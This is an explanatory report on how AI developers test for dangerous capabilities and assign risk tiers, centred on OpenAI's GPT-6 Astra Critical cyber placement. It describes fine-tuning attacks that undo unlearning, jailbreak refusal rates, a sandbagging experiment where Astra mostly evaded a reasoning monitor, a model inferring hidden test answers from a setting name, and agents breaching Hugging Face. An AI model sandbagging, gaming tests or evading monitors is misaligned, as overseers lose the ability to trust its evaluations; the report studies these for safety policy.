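| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Prompting raised the score of the model treated with Representation Rerouting only from 26% to 28%, so an evaluator who tried nothing else would have found little. Tampering raised it to 66%, close to the original. The fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. The last model in the table resisted, but it often struggled to write fluently, so its resistance is of little use.

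The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The team then tested a private attack from AISI, which most team members couldn't see, as a stand-in for a future jailbreak. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

That is a strong regularity, but it isn't a strict bound, because it failed on five models. The 65 models also aren't independent, since they all descend from one model and most are snapshots of the same eight training runs. In the first row of the table, which covers the original model before any unlearning, the best prompt attack reached 75%, higher than the best tampering attack at 71%. Tampering seems to be a good predictor of how well prompt attacks can do when somebody has suppressed knowledge that the model still holds. There is less evidence that it shows how far an ordinary model can go,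 and the main experiment tested recall of facts rather than long tasks with tools.

A developer could reasonably use both approaches and take the higher result. Che and colleagues predicted the result of the worst prompt attack from four other attacks. The correlation between the predicted and true results rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included tampering. They caution that other models may behave differently.

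### How late would a test notice?

A developer that tests each new model will eventually detect most dangerous abilities, but possibly some time after they appear. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this delay mathematically. The paper places danger on a single scale and gives each level a *test sensitivity*, the rate at which the tests detect that level. It estimates a model's danger as the highest level that any test detects. Because the paper assumes no false alarms, this estimate can never be too high.

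If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, and a model's true danger is a distance *d* past the threshold, then:

chance that every test misses the crossing = e^(−kd)

If a model is one unit past the threshold, the chance of a miss is 14% with a sensitivity of 2 and 61% with a sensitivity of 0.5. Because e^(−3) is about 5%, the chance of detection reaches 95% when *kd* reaches 3, which is the 3/n rule in another form.

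Bova and colleagues ran examples that rated danger from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising by one unit per time step. They compared two test suites, one four times as sensitive as the other. The stronger suite detected the crossing after 0.5 steps on average, and the weaker one after 1.5. The weaker suite had just under a 10% chance of never detecting it. When they assumed that nobody had built good tests for levels above 6, that chance rose to 40%, while the stronger suite's was still only about 10%. When they set the threshold above the level where good tests became scarce, both suites missed the crossing more than 80% of the time.

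Tests aimed beyond the threshold therefore matter, since a model that the first tests miss will be more capable by the next round. But Bova and colleagues also found that focusing all testing on one threshold hides the trend leading up to it. They recommend splitting the budget between harder tests and tests near the current capability estimate. They also warn that competition between developers can reduce the time for building harder tests, in which case early results look accurate but soon become unreliable.

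These figures are only illustrative. Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that real test sensitivities are hard to infer from published evaluations. The results are probably too optimistic because the formula assumes that each extra test adds an independent chance of detection. If every test uses the same poor scaffold, all of them may miss the same ability, and the lag then lasts until somebody improves the scaffold.

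A developer relying on precursors needs the lag to be shorter than the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability, but nobody has good estimates of either.

### Which rule-outs are defensible

Ruling out a capability is most defensible when the model falls far short on skills that the attack requires. Near misses are much weaker evidence, partly because small improvements in several skills compound. Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all work, and a model succeeds at each step 80% of the time. It completes the whole attack about 11% of the time. If a better scaffold raises its success rate at each step to 95%, which is plausible, it completes the attack about 60% of the time. But if the model succeeds at each step only 10% of the time, doubling that to 20% still leaves it about a one-in-ten-million chance of completing the attack. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that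 barely fails at every component might learn what it lacks while doing the task, from the material in front of it.

A low score doesn't always mean that a model is far from having a capability. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on buffer overflows, so it could already exploit some of them, and the better scaffold made it do so reliably. A score of zero is also hard to interpret, as OpenAI found with its cyber ranges. Evaluators need easier versions of the task, or credit for partial progress, to distinguish a model that failed at the first step from one that failed at the last.

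The helpful-only version of the invented hacking model solved 35 exercises against a threshold of 40, which is too close to rule out the capability, whatever the confidence interval. Suppose instead that a fine-tuned version, with good tools and a large token budget, solved three of the beginners' exercises and made no progress on the others. If every plausible way of breaking into a hospital required the skills tested by the beginners' exercises, the developer could fairly say that the model wouldn't enable a small criminal group to break in.

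That finding would apply to the group in the threat model as long as the weights stayed secure and attackers' methods didn't change much. It would be weaker for a state with its own specialists, and weaker still for an open-weight model, which people can keep improving for years. For a model acting on its own, evaluators have no human attacker to outperform, so they can argue only from how far the model falls short. That gap shrinks on one skill after another as models improve, and developers increasingly report that they "cannot rule out" an ability instead of claiming that it is absent.

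## How do developers decide which tier a model is in?

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability still has to put its model in a tier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all do this by combining test scores with judgement, though they set different thresholds and give them different names. Biology is the easiest area to compare because all three have thresholds for it.

| Developer | Lower line | Higher line |
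|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat | Critical: the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without people |
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons | CB-2: the model could significantly help more capable groups make new weapons that could do far more damage |
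| Google DeepMind | Alert threshold: a test result suggesting that the model may soon reach a Critical Capability Level | Critical Capability Level: the model gives groups with low to medium resources enough uplift to add severe expected harm |

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below its Critical Capability Level as an early warning, not a separate tier. The company set out its wording for the level in September 2025. Earlier that year, its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for cyberattack but not the level itself, and the company responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. Once a model reaches the level, the company has to make a case that its safeguards are adequate before general release.

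OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies the High and Critical tiers to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as well. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) adds that the rules call for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

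Anthropic used to tie its thresholds to numbered *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs), each a package of safeguards. An ability much like CB-1 required ASL-3, which included stronger filters on weapons-related answers and better protection of the weights. Anthropic made its best-known precautionary decision under this older system.

Developers can also change what a tier triggers. Before April 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Its new framework let it release High models with suitable safeguards, and adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

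### From a test score to a tier

OpenAI gives many of its tests an *indicative threshold*, a score that suggests a model may have reached a tier. One example is ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions so that the model has to give a short answer in its own words. Each question describes a published protocol with a serious error, gives the failed result, and asks how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the same test.

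OpenAI set the indicative threshold at the 80th percentile of the scientists' scores, which was 54%. A model that scores above 54% has done better on this test than about four in five of the scientists. Only 19 scientists took the test, so the threshold depends heavily on how the best four or so performed, and a different group could easily have moved it by several points.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on ProtocolQA and three similar tests for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. The adjusted score counts every refusal as correct, and OpenAI treats this score as a cautious upper bound.

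| Test | Indicative threshold | Where the threshold comes from | Astra's score | Adjusted for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (108 questions) | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | The most common expert answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
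| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra fell about nine questions short of the threshold on ProtocolQA, even with refusals counted in its favour. OpenAI still treated it as High in biology because it exceeded the thresholds on the other three tests. No single indicator decides the tier, and OpenAI also considers red-teaming, outside tests and earlier laboratory uplift studies. It calls the High placement precautionary and says that further laboratory studies might change it.

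Astra's unadjusted scores on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench are only seven points apart. The results fall on opposite sides of their thresholds mainly because the experts found ProtocolQA much easier. So whether a model falls above or below a threshold depends partly on which experts took the test and how hard they found it.

Refusals make the largest difference on the tacit-knowledge test. Astra's scores there correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or partial answers, and six mistakes. If Astra had been as accurate on those 16 questions as on the 44 it answered, it would have scored about 86%, so counting refusals as correct probably doesn't fully explain the high adjusted score. SecureBio, which tested Astra independently, instead leaves out the questions a model refuses. That would also give 86% here, but the score would be too high if the model tended to refuse the questions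 it found hardest.

OpenAI believes the tacit-knowledge test may be saturated, meaning models now score too close to the top for the test to distinguish between them. The company thinks TroubleshootingBench is also approaching saturation and is considering retiring both. Of the four tests, that would leave the virology questions, where Astra scores above the threshold, and ProtocolQA, where it scores below. The decision would then depend even more on the evidence outside the table.

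OpenAI had less evidence to guide its choice of thresholds for the Critical biology tier. Its four current tests ask a model to predict the results of laboratory experiments, including how changes to a protein affect its function, and they have no simple equivalent of a practising scientist's exam score. OpenAI consulted outside experts about the thresholds, surveying 14 of them for three of the tests, and calls its choices preliminary. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. On the protein test, for example, its best score was 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction.

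OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version on three of these tests. It did slightly better than the ordinary model on two and slightly worse on the third, so refusals don't explain the shortfall. This comparison can't show whether better tools or further training would have closed the gap.

Fixed tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to biology. OpenAI retired an earlier protein-binding test partly because some versions of the model still in training had inferred how many answers were correct. The test was supposed to hide that number, but a software setting had "single_true" in its name.

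Astra stayed below the High tier in AI self-improvement. One test gives models 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra solved 78%, which OpenAI says is still below its indicative threshold. Astra also improved on its predecessor at making a small language model train faster, but OpenAI points out that this doesn't show it could design and run a leading-scale training project.

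After the tests, OpenAI writes a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on how it would contain the risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's safety leaders, reviews both. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

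### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

A developer can apply a tier's safeguards without concluding that the model has the ability the tier describes. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model crossed the ASL-3 threshold. It could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. In one trial, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic judged this result too close to its level of concern to dismiss.

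OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It had warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching High in biology, and in July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use software on a person's behalf. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that ChatGPT agent received the High rating. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the High safeguards anyway.

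In cybersecurity, test scores rose rapidly before OpenAI treated any model as High. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% on it that November. In December, OpenAI told Axios that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, in February 2026. Again, the company lacked definitive evidence, this time that the model could automate an attack from start to finish. But high scores on hacking puzzles and known software flaws suggested that the model was close enough to justify treating it as High.

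The same month, Anthropic faced the problem one tier higher with Claude Opus 4.6. Its automated tests could largely no longer show whether the model was below the next threshold for AI research, so it relied partly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but said that clearly ruling this out might soon be difficult or impossible.

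A staff survey can capture experience of long, untidy work that a fixed test would miss. But the respondents were few, worked for the company selling the model, and were predicting what better tools might achieve. Their answers are much weaker evidence for ruling out a capability than a model's failure on tasks that a junior researcher would find easy.

These four decisions rested on different kinds of evidence, but each involved a model near a tier boundary. Because OpenAI can place a model in a tier as a precaution, "High" can mean either that OpenAI believes the model has the capability or that it can't rule the capability out. The safeguards may be the same in both cases, but anyone using the tier to judge what a model can do needs to know which one applies.

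### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI rated the GPT-5.6 models, Astra's predecessors, High in cybersecurity. It said they could find flaws and build parts of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. In testing, they couldn't carry out autonomous attacks from end to end, but that changed while Astra was still in development.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances, and experts had assessed the results. OpenAI reached its conclusion the night before the announcement. It had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, but it immediately paused all internal work with the model except work that met stricter security requirements.

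OpenAI's definition gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in cyber:

- it can find and build working exploits for *zero-days*, flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, of every severity level in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human help;
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

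Neither condition includes a test score, so someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. One piece of evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the later fix, then tries to use the flaw to gain increasing control over the program, up to running code of its choice.

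ExploitBench gives partial credit at 16 checkpoints and combines five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt ends with the model running its own code, that flaw counts as fully solved. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so the test could not measure how far the model's ability extended beyond that score.

Contamination was also a problem, because the flaws were old enough for Astra to have learned about them in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one, sketched an attack based on it, and succeeded. This takes skill, but it is weak evidence that a model can find a new flaw in a system it hasn't seen.

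OpenAI responded by building a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two zero-days, which are better evidence for the tier than the perfect score because Astra couldn't have memorised flaws that nobody had reported. The published results came from a version with fewer cyber restrictions than the one ordinary customers get.

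Other tests supported the same conclusion. Sandbox Bench consists of 22 targets similar to software OpenAI uses internally, and all but one of the flaws in it were zero-days. Astra broke into ten of the targets, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. In another test, models had to analyse 262 programs without the source code. Astra fully solved 99.2% of them within four attempts, up from 68.7%.

The expert-led tests came closest to the definition. In a laboratory, OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, their source code, ordinary research tools and a goal. Astra could use the web and run up to 64 subagents, or helper copies. The specialists supervised for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. In most AI-assisted work of this kind, an expert chooses the promising leads and stops work on dead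 ends.

Astra first broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The specialists then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the official release's security features, so they asked it to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the final attack, opening a web page was enough to let Astra run commands on the computer. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

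The follow-up on the official release largely answers the fair objection that the target in the first browser test wasn't hardened. But the results still cover only two targets. OpenAI withheld their names and configurations so that attackers couldn't use the flaws before the makers fixed them, which means outsiders can't repeat the tests.

Outside testing by Irregular provided a partial check. On Irregular's test of real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

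This seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim about hardened systems, but the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", and they tested under different conditions. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, while OpenAI's specialists gave it web access. Together, the results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in some well-defended products by itself, but weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems. OpenAI's placement is reasonable given how quickly Astra had improved on its predecessor, and if it is wrong, it is too cautious.

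### The safeguards that followed

OpenAI planned for two ways that Astra could cause severe harm. An attacker could use it to break into important systems, or Astra could do harm without anyone asking it to. Because the second could happen before release, much of the work concerned the company's own computers. OpenAI encrypted Astra's weights, isolated its test environments and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools. The monitors could call a human to stop a job. Astra also had to pass tests of its behaviour before employees could use it widely.

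Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to make its training systems more secure. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

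To prepare Astra for release, OpenAI trained it to refuse more reliably and added monitoring to detect unauthorised actions by the model. On the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first, with wider access to follow for approved defenders. With ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build an exploit that demonstrates a flaw, compared with 92% with the defenders' access.

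It is harder to tell how much the formal tier constrained development. OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical in the same post in which it said that the safeguards were sufficient for release. By then it had been working under stricter controls for weeks while continuing smaller-scale training. This may be how the framework should work, with the developer preparing as soon as it can't rule out the ability. But because OpenAI announced both conclusions together, outsiders can't see whether it would have stopped if Astra had reached the Critical threshold before the safeguards were ready.

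### Claude Opus 5.5 and the higher biology line

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) but not as having reached the higher threshold for new ones (CB-2). In biology, this is close to the tier OpenAI gave Astra, which is High but not Critical.

A developer can base a cyber tier on a successful attack. OpenAI could watch Astra break into a real browser in a laboratory and report the flaw to the browser's makers. No responsible developer would ask a model to help create a new biological weapon to see whether it worked, so evidence about CB-2 has to come from safer proxies. Keeping a model below CB-2 therefore depends on a rule-out, with all the premises a rule-out needs. Developers will probably have to assign the higher biology tiers based on an accumulation of worrying proxy results or an admission that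 they can no longer exclude the ability.

The tier labels also aren't directly equivalent across companies. Anthropic's CB-2 describes help to a capable group, while OpenAI's Critical tier for biology also covers a model that does the entire job without people. Two companies could agree on every test score for the same model and still place it in different tiers.

### Who can check the decision?

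METR found in its review of gpt-oss that OpenAI had not published its criteria for reaching High. OpenAI replied that it has internal, pre-registered thresholds, meaning it sets them before seeing a model's results. If so, staff can't quietly change them after a disappointing score. But outsiders have to take the company's word for what the thresholds were and when it set them.

The Astra system card partly answers METR. It gives the indicative threshold for each biology test, explains where most of the thresholds came from, and publishes the scores, so readers can see that three of the four High indicators exceeded their thresholds. The scores don't show how OpenAI would have weighed two indicators out of four, or three scores just below their thresholds alongside a worrying uplift trial. The published condition for Critical in cyber is described in words, which makes the final judgement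 even harder to reproduce.

Some discretion is useful because it lets evaluators throw out a broken test or respond to something that nobody thought to measure. Under a strict formula, ExploitBench would still have counted as a valid measure after OpenAI discovered the contamination. A strict formula would also reward a developer for tuning its model to stay just below a published threshold. But discretion also allows a company to discount inconvenient results, and readers may not be able to tell whether a result was discounted for a good reason.

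Most of the people making that judgement work for the developer, and the executives who make the final decision also have products to sell. Outside testers such as Irregular and SecureBio contribute evidence but don't assign the tier. The Astra decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes choose a tier that requires extra time and computing power, but the company might act differently in a closer case, where a lower tier would be easier to defend.

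Sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is another problem, and even an honest developer might not be able to solve it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told to underperform and avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught nearly all of the deliberate errors. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's, and none on a programming test.

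OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company probably couldn't catch it reliably. Astra was told to sandbag in that experiment, so the result isn't evidence that it held back on the tests that decided its tier. Sandbagging also doesn't cast doubt on its cyber placement, because a model can't produce a successful exploit by underperforming. But the findings that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement both depend on its low scores reflecting its actual ability. For those two findings, a transcript with no sign of sandbagging is much weaker reassurance than it was for the previous model.

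### Tier decisions since October 2026

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for operating desktop software. Like Astra, Terra meets the Critical threshold in cyber, and it keeps the protections that OpenAI built for Astra. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI released Terra to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, at a tenth of Astra's price per token, for work such as copying details from invoices into accounting software.

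Less than two months after the first Critical placement, the tier included a mass-market product. This was possible because the tier requires adequate safeguards, not secrecy or a small customer base. With a mass-market product, far more people could exploit any weakness in those safeguards, and at a lower cost per attempt.

On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a third Critical model, trained specifically to find and test exploitable flaws. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* notes that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High. OpenAI's researchers used the new model to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, of which 588 were previously unknown. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that they also found 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox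 browser. OpenAI initially gave access only to selected customers approved for security work. GPT-6 Cyber and Terra are in the same tier but have very different rules about who can use them, so a reader can't tell from the tier alone how restricted a model is.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework behind these decisions because models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. In late October, Help Net Security still cited the April 2025 version's definition of Critical.

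OpenAI has added checks in addition to its tiers. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. OpenAI now also uses safety cases and requires stronger evidence about a model's behaviour during training. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These reviews are still internal: the Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions at each stage, and the board committee provides oversight.

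A model with dangerous cyber abilities can do damage while it is still in training, as the Hugging Face breach showed. If OpenAI assigned a tier only at release, it would be too late to prevent that damage. Reviews at each stage could catch these abilities earlier if OpenAI runs demanding enough tests on unfinished models.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggested comparing models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. At the first threshold, the assessment would focus mainly on whether people can monitor what a model is doing.

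Perplexity would be easy to measure, and a developer couldn't lower it by making the model refuse questions. But it measures general ability, while the existing tiers describe particular dangers. A model trained specifically for hacking might barely improve at predicting text while becoming much better at breaking into computers. Perplexity could tell a developer when to rerun the more demanding tests, but someone would still have to judge from the results whether the model had crossed a tier's threshold.

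## Should a tier reflect the worst case?

A developer has to decide whose use of a model counts before it can judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. The invented hacking model solved 35 exercises when a helpful-only version had tools and 50 after further training, and the threshold for the higher tier was 40. Two developers could accept these results and choose different tiers if one was worried about people with only chat access and the other about people who can retrain the model.

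People disagree about what a tier should reflect. Some say the highest capability anyone could elicit, and others say what a realistic attacker could elicit. A third group would count only the risk a model adds to what attackers can already get elsewhere.

To compare these standards, suppose two models perform identically in tests. Anyone can download the open model's weights, while the hosted model is available only through a service its developer monitors. Suppose also that criminals can already download an older model that solves 47 exercises after the same further training.

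| What the tier certifies | Open model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| The highest capability anyone could elicit | At least 50: higher tier | At least 50: higher tier |
| What a criminal group could elicit | 50, because the group can retrain the model: higher tier | About 35, if nobody steals the weights: lower tier |
| The risk added to what is already available | Three points more than the older model: lower tier | None, because the older model is more useful to the group: lower tier |

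### The highest capability anyone could elicit

The main argument for this standard is that nobody knows in advance who will attack or which methods they will use. A technique that takes a specialist team this year may be free to download next year. If the model's weights are open, the developer can't respond to that change. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, points out that attackers can disable the safeguards on a downloaded model and retrain it in secret. This standard also stops a developer from getting a lower tier by assuming a weaker attacker.

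Basing a tier on the worst case makes the most sense for harm by a model acting on its own. Evaluators then have no human attacker to outperform, so they have to get close to what Barnett and Thiergart call the model's "true limit".

For misuse, though, the standard could put every model in the top tier. Someone with unlimited data and computing power could keep training a weak model until it became a strong one. The original weights would then hardly matter, and the tier would mostly reflect the resources available for training.

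One fix is to cap the effort, for example at a small fraction of the computing used in the original training. But whoever sets the cap has to justify it by how much effort somebody might plausibly put in. In practice, this standard becomes the realistic-attacker standard with a very capable attacker.

### What a realistic attacker could elicit

Misuse safeguards exist to stop particular kinds of people, so it is reasonable to base a tier on what those people could do. This standard is also easier to support with evidence, since evaluators only have to outperform those people.

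It has a circularity problem, however. The hosted model gets the lower tier only if its weights are secure, but that tier may allow weaker security. If it does, someone may steal the weights, retrain the model and reach 50.

To avoid this, evaluators can leave out any safeguard that the tier is supposed to trigger. The hosted model then needs two scores, one for an attacker who uses the service and one for an attacker who has stolen the weights.

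A developer could also choose the wrong attacker, or a conveniently weak one. As METR pointed out about gpt-oss, an attacker with very little money can use weights that somebody else has retrained.

### The risk a model adds

A restriction prevents harm only if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. If the developer withheld the open model, criminals could still reach 47 with the older one, while every legitimate user would go without the new model. OpenAI made this argument as part of its case for releasing gpt-oss.

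Added risk depends on what evaluators compare the model with. Zhang writes that developers who assume different attackers are each "measuring a delta against a different zero". Two companies could therefore report the same small increase and mean different things by it.

The baseline for comparison can also rise with each release. Suppose five developers release open models in turn, scoring 36, 39, 42, 45 and 48. Each model scores only three points higher than the one before, so if nobody treats three points as significant, none of the five enters the higher tier, even though the last three pass its threshold of 40. Wallace and colleagues warned about this in their paper on gpt-oss.

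A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, prevents the drift. But it may require a developer to restrict a model that adds nothing to what attackers have today, and avoiding such restrictions is the main attraction of the standard.

Some developers' policies take added risk into account. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI and Anthropic both have clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. Meta's commitment to stop development covered models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Read literally, this commitment might not cover either of two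 equally dangerous models released in the same week.

The review warns that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. That seems right. The argument about availability is still a good one, but it fits better in the release decision than in the tier. A developer could place the open model in the higher tier, release it anyway because the older model is nearly as dangerous, and say so publicly. Readers would then know how dangerous the model is and could separately judge the reason for releasing it.

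### How sure does a developer have to be?

Testing will leave some doubt whichever standard a developer uses, so the developer needs a rule for how much doubt to accept. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability. Let *C* be the loss from restricting a model that lacks it, and *L* the loss from leaving a dangerous model in the lower tier.

If the developer chooses the higher tier, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, at an expected cost of (1 − p)C. If it chooses the lower tier, the expected loss is pL. The higher tier is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

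p > C / (C + L)

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless restriction (L = 99C), *p* only has to exceed 1%. If it is three times as bad, *p* has to exceed 25%.

The hosted model scored 35, five points below the threshold. Suppose the evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a criminal group using the service could raise that score by five points. The lower tier is then right only if a missed danger is less than nine times as bad as a needless restriction. Many people would say it is far more than nine times as bad when the danger is attacks on hospitals, so even the hosted model may belong in the higher tier under the realistic-attacker standard.

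A 1% limit is also very hard to meet through testing. In the earlier example, which started from a 30% chance of a dangerous ability, a good search that found nothing still left about a 4% chance that the model had it. To get below 1%, the search would have to find the ability about 98% of the time when it exists. A precautionary tier can therefore be reasonable even when a developer has no definitive evidence of danger, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both said of their own models.

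### Disagreement about the costs

People can put very different numbers into this formula. Suppose a successful attack would do $100 billion of damage. Then *L* is $1 billion for someone who thinks a model with the capability has a 1% chance of leading to such an attack, and $10 billion for someone who thinks the chance is 10%. They might also disagree about whether a needless restriction costs $10 million, for a short delay, or $100 million, for a long one that holds up research and security work. The table shows how high *p* has to be in each case to justify the higher tier.

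| Loss from a missed danger | Needless restriction costs $10 million | Needless restriction costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 1.0% |

If *p* is 3%, three of the four combinations favour the higher tier and one the lower, so people could agree on every test result and still disagree about the tier.

Developers' frameworks don't give enough information for outsiders to fill in these numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. None of the 12 frameworks in the review defines acceptable risk as a combination of numerical severity and probability. The developer also bears much of *C*, through lost sales, while most of *L* would fall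 on other people, which is a reason for someone outside the company to set or at least check the numbers.

The rule also assumes that the higher tier's safeguards work. If they would prevent only half of the loss, the developer should use half of *L*, which raises a 1% limit to nearly 2%. The developer should also subtract from *L* the burden that restrictions place on legitimate users even when the danger is real.

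The hosted and open models also need different values of *L*. A developer that discovers it has misjudged a hosted model can add filters or withdraw the model. If a quick response would avert 90% of the loss, *L* drops from 99C to 9.9C, and the limit rises from 1% to about 9%. The developer of an open model can't respond this way, so *L* stays high.

But restricting an open model can also sacrifice more of its benefits. The developer of a hosted model can give approved users wider access and keep everyone else on a limited version. Once weights are public, everyone has the same access, so the only effective restriction is to withhold them. The developer can still offer the model through a service and publish the weights later if the evidence improves. It can't withdraw the weights after publishing them, which favours waiting when *p* is uncertain.

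### The burden on defenders

Restrictions on hacking ability also affect people who protect computer systems. Under GPT-6 Astra's ordinary safeguards, a hospital's security team that OpenAI hasn't approved gets about as little help with exploits as an attacker would.

Supporters of open models argue that wide access lets more people find and fix flaws. Zhang thinks it is increasingly unclear whether this will hold, because an attacker needs only one working exploit while defenders have to guard every route in. He cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

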